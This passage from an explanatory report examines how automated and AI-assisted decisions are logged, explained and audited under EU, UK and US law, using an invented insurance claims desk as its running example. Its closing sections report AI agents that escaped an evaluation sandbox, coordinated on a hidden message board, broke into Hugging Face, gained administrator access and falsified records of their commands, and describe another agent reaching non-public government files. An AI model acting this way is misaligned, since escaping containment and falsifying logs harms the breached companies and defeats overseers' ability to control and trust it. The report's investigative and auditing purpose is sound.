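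The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would then have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

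The invented desk could run into the same problem. Suppose it buys a fraud score from another company and sends every claim that scores above 80 to a reviewer. In one month, reviewers decline 396 of 400 such claims. Every record has a review event, but the supplier's score may still be the automated decision under this ruling. The 99% decline rate doesn't settle the question, since all 396 claims might be fraudulent. The desk would have to show what else the reviewers relied on, so each record needs the score, its supplier and version, and the reviewer's own reasons. Planting a claim with a wrongly high score would also test whether reviewers ever overrule it.

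### What the explanation must describe

A firm that makes an automated decision under Article 22 has to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request. The CJEU considered what this means in an Austrian case where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe the procedure and principles actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

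A company can't refuse access simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" are the most demanding for record-keeping. The Austrian court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was wrong, because it showed the customer's credit as very good when the real assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A firm can easily make this mistake if it writes explanations from a general description of its system. The desk can instead write them from the decision record of the claim itself.

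The recorded reasons are harder to handle, because a language model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced its output. The ruling also concerned a credit assessment, not a model that writes its own explanation. The insurer should therefore describe the steps it can prove, such as what the system read and which rule it had to apply, and say that the stated reasons came from the model. A statement about what would have changed the result, such as "A photograph of a dry kitchen from February would have led us to pay", is a prediction, and the desk should test it on the original model before putting it in a letter.

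### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act generally allows a firm to make significant decisions by solely automated means if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the medical report in an injury claim.

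The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, so the desk can't write software that decides whether a review was meaningful. A field reading "meaningful involvement: yes" would record a legal conclusion that a court might reject three years later. The facts in the review event, such as what the reviewer opened and added, are more useful. An approval that took 1.2 seconds, the average reported at Cigna, would be very hard to defend.

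The insurer could avoid much of this sorting by offering the safeguards to everyone, whether or not a person reviewed their claim. If 1% of the day's 10,000 customers asked for a fresh look and each request took 15 minutes, staff would have another 25 hours of work a day, but this would protect customers whose claims the insurer had wrongly classed as reviewed. The insurer would still need accurate records, because it has to tell people truthfully how it decided their claims.

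### Reasons that a firm owes in either mode

American lenders have the same duty to notify applicants and explain refusals whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It can't just state that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The lender generally has to keep a consumer's application records for 25 months after notifying them of the decision.

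The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty to give specific reasons applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty comes from the regulation, so it applies regardless of the status of either circular.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that American courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If those grounds already state the determining reason, the agency may elaborate on it later but may not supply a new one. The rule doesn't bind a private insurer, but it illustrates the value of freezing reasons before dispatch. As Brandes points out, a reader can't distinguish an accurate account written later from a rationalisation.

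### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. A bank's system for refusing loans would therefore be high-risk. The invented desk's system probably would not be, because home and motor claims are not on the list.

Under the AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help organisations identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. The logging duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which include AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The EU postponed the other duties for high-risk systems, including oversight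 and retention, to the same dates.

The relevant articles mostly apply in both modes:

| Article | Duty | Effect of human review |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically | None |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override its output and stop it | No general requirement to approve each decision |
| 19 | The provider keeps logs under its control for at least six months | None |
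| 26(6) | The organisation using the system keeps logs under its control for at least six months | None |
| 86 | An affected person can obtain an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The explanation has to reflect what the person and the system each did |

Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer approve every refusal. To explain the system's role truthfully, the bank would need to know whether the officer had changed the system's proposal or accepted it.

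Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. With some exceptions, Article 14 requires two people to verify such a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, such as one that refuses loans, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to name a reviewer.

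*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* treats logs without such information as insufficient for conformity in high-risk work that people and AI share. This reading is possible because oversight is hard to monitor without knowing who exercised it. But the article requires events "relevant for" its purposes, and only the biometric paragraph mentions names. A bank's log that names no reviewers therefore doesn't necessarily break the law, and a log that satisfies Article 12 may not prove meaningful involvement under the GDPR.

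Six months is also a minimum, and often too short. A customer in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so an insurer that deleted everything after six months could lose most of its evidence before a case began. But the GDPR forbids storing identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on SCHUFA and a related ruling, describes how German credit agencies kept information about people's release from debt for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted it after six months. The court held that the agencies could not keep it longer than the register did. The desk should therefore set a period for each type of data and record the reason, such as six years for the decision and its basis but much less for the log of which photographs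 a reviewer enlarged.

### The unfinished logging standard

Article 12 doesn't specify how to design a log, and engineers have been waiting for a technical standard that does. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model, for use with a risk management system.

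The cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026) shows that national bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in mid-November. *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from Germany's standards body, DIN, already uses the title ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the European version is also a final draft. The year in that title is weak evidence that the international version has been published.

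Following a published international standard would not by itself give a company a presumption that it meets the AI Act's requirements. A company gets that presumption by following a European harmonised standard, and only for the requirements that standard covers. Smith explains that harmonised standards build on the international work and map it to the Act. The European standard for logging is a separate document, prEN 18229-1, which went out for comment on 28 May 2026. The catalogue of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. If the bodies meet that date, companies with Annex III systems that wait for the final text will have only about six months to change their software before Article 12 applies.

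### Europe's public database of moderation decisions

Online platforms in the EU already label very large numbers of decisions by how much automation they involved. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts because the material is illegal or breaks the service's terms. According to Brandes's summary of Article 17, the statement must cover the restriction (including its territory and duration where relevant), the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, and the ways to seek redress. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission.

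The database has one field for whether automated means detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The distinction is useful because software may find a suspicious post that a person then removes, or a user may report a post that software removes. Similarly, under the invented desk's routing rule, a reviewer decides a claim that software has flagged as suspicious.

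In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days. That is about 21 million a day, or as many as the desk's 10,000 daily decisions every 41 seconds or so. The statements came from 367 active platforms, which labeled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage gives every statement equal weight, so the platforms that submit the most statements influence it most. Google Shopping has submitted a particularly large share, mostly about product listings, so the 43% is a poor guide to how social media companies treat people's posts.

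The most frequently reported violation was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a user learns very little. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the database's design is partly responsible, though platforms may also be choosing the vaguest category to avoid scrutiny. The paper compared the categories with platforms' own rules and found that the categories overlapped and fitted some kinds of service badly. Part of the evidence came from an AI classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator, and the study could not determine how much of the problem came from the design rather than from unwilling platforms.

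Brandes tested the database format against ten questions that a decision record should cover. The format covered four in full, two in part and four not at all. The missing four were why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depended on, whether someone could derive the decision again, and how to challenge it. Although the public version leaves out how to challenge a decision, users should receive that information in their own notices. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Of these, 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, but there was no independent human coder. The sample is far too small to estimate a rate for billions of statements, but it shows how a platform can complete the form without giving an explanation.

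### Can anyone trust the automation labels?

Large platforms also publish periodic reports with moderation totals, so researchers can compare two accounts of the same activity. The EU standardised these reports from July 2025, and the European Commission has promoted the matching categories as a way to check consistency at scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked consistency for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, using all 630 million statements those platforms submitted in the second half of 2025.

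Some of the labels were difficult to believe:

| Platform | Labels in the database | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | The share in its own report was fairly similar |
| Facebook and Instagram | No fully automated decisions | Their own reports described extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% detected without automation, then partially automated decisions | Its own report gave a very high share of solely automated actions |
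| X | Almost no automation | Nearly every decision came on the day someone created the content |

Trujillo and colleagues call X's labels implausible. For the labels to be correct, somebody would have had to notice almost every item, report it and get a human decision on the day it appeared. People could have handled the volume of decisions. X submitted about 218,000 statements, or roughly 1,200 a day, which would take about 60 hours of work a day at three minutes each. The statements covered only illegal content, almost all of it labelled as synthetic media, while X's own report included nearly 21 million actions under its terms that never appeared in the database.

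Facebook's problem looks different. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially and fully automated decisions together, the gap between Facebook's statements and its report was relatively small. The company may have called the same decisions "partially automated" in one place and "automated" in the other. The researchers ask the Commission for clearer definitions, which are necessary because platforms could label the same decisions differently. If a person rejects one image and software removes 5,000 copies, one platform might describe the removals as fully automated, another as partially automated, and a third as human decisions. At the claims desk they would all count as autonomous.

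YouTube's advertising figures show that a platform can count its actions consistently and still label them inconsistently. The database contained 48.98 million actions taken on YouTube's own initiative under its terms, and the report contained 48.25 million. The proportions of automated actions, however, differed by 1.5 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

*h* = |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂|

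Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions. The measure runs from 0, when they are equal, to π, when one is 0% and the other 100%. A value of 1.5 could mean 84% in one source and 16% in the other. An auditor who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

In other cases, the totals in the database and the companies' reports differed. For users' content on YouTube, the database had about 170,000 such actions and the company's report had nearly 30 million. LinkedIn had 150,000 in the database and 4 million in its report. If most actions are missing, even accurate labels on the rest can't show what share of decisions people reviewed. Some statements also arrived late, although the DSA requires them "without undue delay". Half of X's took more than about 31 days, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days of the six months.

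*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the missing automation labels at X, Facebook and Instagram. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that earlier work found platforms formally complying while omitting many optional but informative details. Much of this research comes from the same group in Italy, so the findings aren't fully independent. The underlying data are public, though, so other researchers can repeat the comparisons.

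Trujillo and colleagues couldn't inspect individual posts or the platforms' internal files. When two accounts contradicted each other, they could tell that at least one was wrong or used different definitions, but not which one. They could conclude even less when accounts agreed. TikTok's two figures were similar, for example, but TikTok supplied both, so a mistake in its internal classification could appear in each. X got the lowest possible score for the quality of its database entries but one of the highest for its reports, so the researchers suspect that separate teams at X prepare them.

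### Labels in trading and driving

Financial firms in the EU have recorded a similar distinction since 2018. When an investment firm reports a trade to its regulator, it includes codes for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and for carrying it out. If a person and an algorithm both took part, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires the firm to determine which had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. This is stricter than a field for "partially automated", because the firm can't choose an answer after a trade goes wrong. But if a trader approved an algorithm's suggestion, the code alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

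The other party to the trade and the trading venue often have their own records of the transaction, so a regulator can check whether, when and at what price it took place. But neither can tell whether a trader or an algorithm at the firm made the decision. Outside evidence is therefore weakest for the label that would interest an auditor of AI decisions.

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's continuous input. The car must have a recorder that logs when the system is switched on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions occur. After a crash, an investigator can use these times to work out whether the system or the driver was in control.

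The recorder captures each change as it happens, which leaves much less discretion than platforms have when they label decisions. It also records the handover request, so an investigator can compare its time with that of the driver's response. A claims desk could do the same by logging when a claim enters a reviewer's queue, when someone opens it and when a timer releases it. Still, a record that the driver took control doesn't prove that the driver was paying attention.

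### What a label is worth without an outside check

Self-reported labels are useful because they commit an organisation to a claim that other evidence may contradict. Nobody could have spotted the problem with Pinterest's labels if the company had published nothing. But a label that no outsider can test shows only what the organisation chose or programmed its software to report. Brandes writes that software can check whether any record has all its parts, but that a false record can pass every check. Brandes also cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the audited party can't show that nothing is missing.

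Organisations may also have a reason to label a decision "human reviewed", because under data protection law they may then escape duties that apply to automated decisions. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who falsified records, changed their timing or content, or put events into favourable categories. A "human reviewed" label therefore deserves more suspicion than a "fully automated" one, which usually brings the firm no such legal advantage.

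Outside auditors can test the labels on billions of decisions by drawing a random sample of identifiers themselves and asking for the corresponding review events before the organisation knows which cases it will have to defend. According to Trujillo and colleagues, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes a similar step for the DSA. They describe checks that compare the database and the published reports with platforms' internal data. Auditors also need an independent count, such as the mail gateway's, to catch decisions missing from the organisation's own list.

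Checking working hours is an even easier test. The invented desk's 2,000 reviews a day should take about 100 hours. If the payroll shows that reviewers worked only 20, they spent at most 36 seconds per claim on average. The auditors would then have good reason to examine individual reviews, whatever the mode field contains.

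## Reconstructing what happened and who is responsible

When a decision harms somebody, an investigator has to trace the harm back to the decision, and the decision back to the people responsible for it. At the invented claims desk, for example, the AI system declined a £900 claim in March for the flooded hallway. The letter went out without review, and the claimant has now complained.

### From the complaint to the correction

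The investigator starts with the harm, using evidence from outside the audit trail. The claimant has a letter dated 12 March but has not been paid, and the mail gateway's list confirms the letter left that evening. The investigator uses the claim number on the letter to find the record, then puts a hold on the record and its encryption key. The record's hash has to match the one the accounting firm holds, and the stored wording has to match the letter. If the desk had no record of the claim, the investigator would look for whatever had bypassed the dispatch point.

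The next step is to recover what the system received on 12 March. The record identifies model 5.2, prompt 31 and flood policy 9, and links to four photographs the claimant took eight days after the leak. According to the recorded reasons, dried stains in two of the photographs show damage from before the leak, which clause 7 excludes.

The investigator can now check the decision against the policy and the desk's procedure. A stain can dry in eight days, so the photographs don't prove older damage and the insurer should have paid. But the record's amount and review fields show that nobody broke the procedure, which lets property claims below £5,000 skip review.

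To find the cause, the investigator compares prompt 31 with prompt 30 and finds a new instruction to treat dried stains as a sign of earlier damage. The investigator then runs the claim 30 times with the instruction and 30 times without it. If the model declines the claim 27 times with the instruction and twice without it, the instruction is very probably the cause. The investigator adds the result to the trail as a new, dated entry.

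The approvals then show who was involved. An analyst wrote the sentence after seeing several fraudulent claims. The head of claims approved prompt 31 after a test on 300 past claims, only four of which involved floods. The claims manager had approved the rule that exempted small property claims from review, and the risk director had accepted an error rate of up to 2% for unreviewed decisions.

The investigator also searches for every claim decided under prompt 31, whether or not a person reviewed it. The £6,200 kitchen claim is on the list because its reasons also include dried stains. That decision stands because the plumber saw the stains in January.

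Finally, the desk pays the £900 with interest, adds a correction that points to the original record, and tells the claimant that its instructions to the AI system were wrong. Other customers who got the same wrong answer should receive a letter and a payment without having to complain. The desk should also record when it learned of the fault, because legal deadlines may run from that moment. For example, if the fault had sent one customer's medical details to another, the GDPR would generally give the insurer 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the data protection authority.

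Some steps can't wait for the investigation to finish, which may take another month. For example, the desk should withdraw prompt 31 as soon as anyone seriously suspects it caused the problem.

### Who answers for the decision in each mode

Suppose the hallway was in a larger house and the same mistake cost the claimant £7,900, so the claim went to a reviewer, who approved the decline.

| Who | £900 claim, no review | £7,900 claim, reviewed | Evidence |
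|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | There was none | Answers for missing the error, if the screen and the time allowed a proper check | Review event |
| Claims manager, who approved the routing rule | Answers for letting flood claims skip review | Did send the claim to a person | Approval and its rationale |
| Head of claims, who approved prompt 31 | Answers for relying on four flood claims | The same | Approval and test results |
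| Model supplier | Answers to the insurer if it changed or misdescribed the model | The same | Version history and contract |
| Senior management | Answers for how many unreviewed claims auditors check | Answers for the reviewers' workload and training | Audit plan and staffing records |

In autonomous mode, most of the reviewer's share of responsibility goes to the claims manager, who decided that the claims didn't need human review. The manager had good grounds for that decision if reviewers had checked 2,000 small flood claims and corrected three, but the later prompt change undermined those grounds. The approvals of autonomous mode and of the prompt change therefore both need dates, so that an investigator can see what each person knew at the time.

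The supplier is blameless here, but if it had changed the model without saying so, the insurer would struggle to prove the supplier was at fault. The desk could run the same 50 old claims through the model every morning and store the decisions. If declines jumped from eight to 15 on 9 March with no change at the insurer's end, the insurer would have a date and some evidence to put to the supplier.

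Responsibility is harder to trace when AI systems pass work to one another. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second chose the add-on during the task. An investigator who relied only on the log would blame the second agent.

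### The company answers to the customer

This division doesn't matter to the claimant, whose contract is with the insurer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how little an internal division of blame helps a company in a dispute with a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's page on bereavement fares, which the chatbot linked to in its answer, ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund on that ground.

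Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

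The chatbot sent its answer without human review. Rivers needed to know what it had written, which Moffatt's screenshot showed, but not which engineer or manager had caused the mistake. Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of the chatbot. A customer without a screenshot would have had a much weaker case, and an airline with a good record of the conversation could have settled the matter quickly.

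The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned misleading information, while the hallway claim concerns money owed under a contract. But an insurer that told the hallway claimant "the AI decided" would probably do no better than Air Canada did.

### When the named person had little control

A detailed record of names can lead a company to blame someone unfairly. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure may fall on a person who had limited control over the automated system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

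One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the plant's electronics signalled a valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because the light was off. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the official inquiry also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

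A claims reviewer could end up in the same position, named on the approval but with no control over the prompt, the screen or the length of the queue. The claims manager could too. If the board ordered a 30% cut in reviews and the manager signed the resulting rule under protest, the trail would show the manager's signature but not the order or the protest.

The record should include people's names, because otherwise nobody inside the company would have to explain anything. It should also show how much control each person had. The approval form can state who asked for the change and which alternatives the approver could choose, and include a box for objections that the approver's manager can't edit. Before blaming anyone, the investigator should ask whether that person could have seen the problem and stopped it. For the reviewer of the £7,900 claim, that depends on whether the screen showed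 the date of the photographs.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The hallway decision took one call to a model, so the faulty sentence was fairly easy to find. An AI agent that works for hours may take hundreds of steps, and the harmful step may come long after the mistake that led to it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the first results on Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs by groups of AI agents. The best of the three methods tested identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

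Newer methods are more accurate. A system called DeFA follows the dependencies between events backwards from the failure. Of the methods its developers compared on Who&When, it was the most accurate at identifying both the agent and the step at fault. Shah and Kathrotia report its rank but not its score, and they see the traces themselves as the main obstacle. Ordinary traces contain prompts and tool calls, but many failures happen while software moves information between them. For example, software often shortens a long history to fit the model's limits. In one test of such software, the shortened version kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set.

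The claims desk could have this problem if the software summarised a 90-page file and left out the date of the photographs. The model might make a sensible decision based on the incomplete summary, but an investigator who had only the file and the decision would blame the model.

To test whether fuller records help, Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 simulated runs and recorded what passed between the agent's stores of information. Their method found the exact faulty step in 16.7% of the runs with a log of tool calls alone, 10.8% with standard monitoring data, and 98.3% with the full records. When they left out the links showing which source each piece of text came from, the result for the full records fell to 48.3%.

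This is strong evidence that missing fields make faults hard to find, but the 98.3% would not carry over to real failures. Shah and Kathrotia chose six families of fault, with 20 runs each, and designed the records to catch such faults. Real failures may involve something that nobody thought to record. People can also disagree about which step was responsible. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of faulty security fixes in which the mistake rarely began with the edit itself, and judges agreed more about the kind of mistake than about exactly where it started.

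Traces also tend to lack approvals, the field that matters most for responsibility. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent traces through software that checks rules about the order of events. The traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. These traces came from research benchmarks, which often have no person to approve anything, so a company's own traces may be better. A company that borrows its logging format from a research tool should check that the format has a field for approvals.

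An investigator who finds the right step has answered only the technical question. Shah and Kathrotia treat dividing legal or organisational responsibility as a separate question, and they cite a mathematical result that makes it look even harder. In groups of people and AI agents who keep reacting to one another, once their combined autonomy is high enough, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once. The hallway case is nowhere near that threshold, since one sentence in a prompt explains it.

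### Working backwards from a conclusion

A reader of a long trace usually wants to know what supports the result, and reading every event in order is slow. LEDGER, the review system by Kim and colleagues, lets the reader work backwards from the conclusion along labelled links. These links record that an action *uses* one file and *produces* another, that a test *checks* a change, or that a finding *supports* a conclusion.

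In their programming example, an AI agent added a function to a code library. The first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one successful test run. A reviewer who follows the links can see that there were two runs, which one tested the safeguard, and therefore how much evidence supports the report's claim.

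For the hallway, the links would run from "decline" to the statement about older damage, then to photographs 1 and 3, then to the date in the camera's data. The mistake is the missing link between the statement and any check of how long a stain takes to dry.

An AI agent draws the links, and Kim and colleagues warn that these links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The researchers haven't measured how often this happens, or whether the same trace would produce the same links twice. The system logs how it built the links, so a reviewer can tell a mistake by the working agent from a mistake in the tracing.

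### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the output. An agent's text may end up in an email or a ticketing system that strips out its origin, or several companies may each hold part of the trace. Nian and colleagues have tested a way to trace the text in such cases. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to work out which agent wrote which passage.

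In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it attributed only about 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. On a simple measure, random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, which suggests that the researchers' measure was stricter, but 24.5% is still far too low to justify an accusation.

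The method also requires somebody to plant the patterns in advance, so it can't help with text from an ordinary system. It recovers the author and order of passages, but not who instructed whom, whether anyone approved the action, or whether the action broke a rule. A firm that plans far enough ahead to plant such patterns could also keep proper records.

### Counting agents in the Hugging Face incident

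The largest test of these ideas so far came in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their main figures rest on different kinds of record:

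| Figure | Record | How the investigators got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board with 1.2 million entries | Software sorted the entries by text pattern and joined fragments of files |
| About 1,200 agents on the board | Transcripts of agents' runs from 7 to 13 July | A text search for the board's address matched 1,196 |
| About 700 agents in the attack | About 1,300 transcripts, including those 1,196 | An AI model read them and flagged agents that attacked or helped |

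Anyone with the transcripts could repeat the text search and get 1,196 again. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement and on a definition that includes preparatory work, such as looking for exposed passwords.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were complete, the investigators drew random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. The transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set. When the investigators repeated the test with that set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. The test was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, like the claims desk's trail and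 its mail gateway's list.

The larger set had gaps too. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they checked their estimates against about 139,000 known times, half were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. The investigators estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

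In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some commands so that it didn't match what ran. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no case of agents successfully deleting messages, but they couldn't rule it out. OpenAI made its copy of the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. A copy from 13 July, or hashes stored elsewhere, would have settled whether any messages had been deleted.

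The investigators also had too much to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for most of the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from several of the twelve transcript searches.

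METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that it made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. Its findings are still far better than an internal report alone, because the investigators asked for more data and showed why they needed it.

The investigators' brief excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so they could count the agents but could not establish which people should have stopped them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public the basic facts sooner.

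### Logs that nobody reads in time

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. By its own account, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found the board, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. The responders shut the service down and preserved its storage. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July.

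So people did read the logs, but what they learned about the board did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI writes that the board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

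Blaming whoever was on call on 27 June is the kind of easy judgement Elish warns about. An investigator would first want to know what that person saw, what instructions they had for stopping a run, and whether anyone had told them about the observations in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

Nobody connected the two companies' investigations until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. Both companies had kept enough evidence to link the investigations, but someone had to compare their records.

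In another case, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal while researching public spending on medicines. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this happened on 18 June and that Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. The magazine doesn't report what OpenAI or Services Australia had logged, or when anyone first read the logs.

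The two dates fit several different failures. Perhaps no system recorded the access as unusual, or one did and nobody looked until September. Perhaps somebody looked in June and didn't recognise a problem, or recognised it and took weeks to pass it on. Better logging would help only with the first of these four failures. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the delay with an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system and staff contained the problem within an hour.

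For the claims desk, this means recording what people do with the trail as well as what goes into it. Suppose an alarm goes off on 4 March because declines under clause 7 have doubled. The trail should show when somebody opened the alarm, what they concluded, and whom they told. If the analyst on duty closes it as "wet weather", that reason should go to the head of claims. The head of claims had approved prompt 31 a few days earlier and could have connected it to the rise in declines before the hallway claimant's letter went out, eight days after the alarm.

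A desk can find out in advance whether its records are good enough. Infosecurity Magazine suggests picking one consequential action by an AI agent from the previous week and trying to explain it using only existing records. The claims desk could draw one reviewed and one unreviewed claim at random every month, give them to someone who has never seen them, and time how long that person takes to name everyone whose decision led to each letter.
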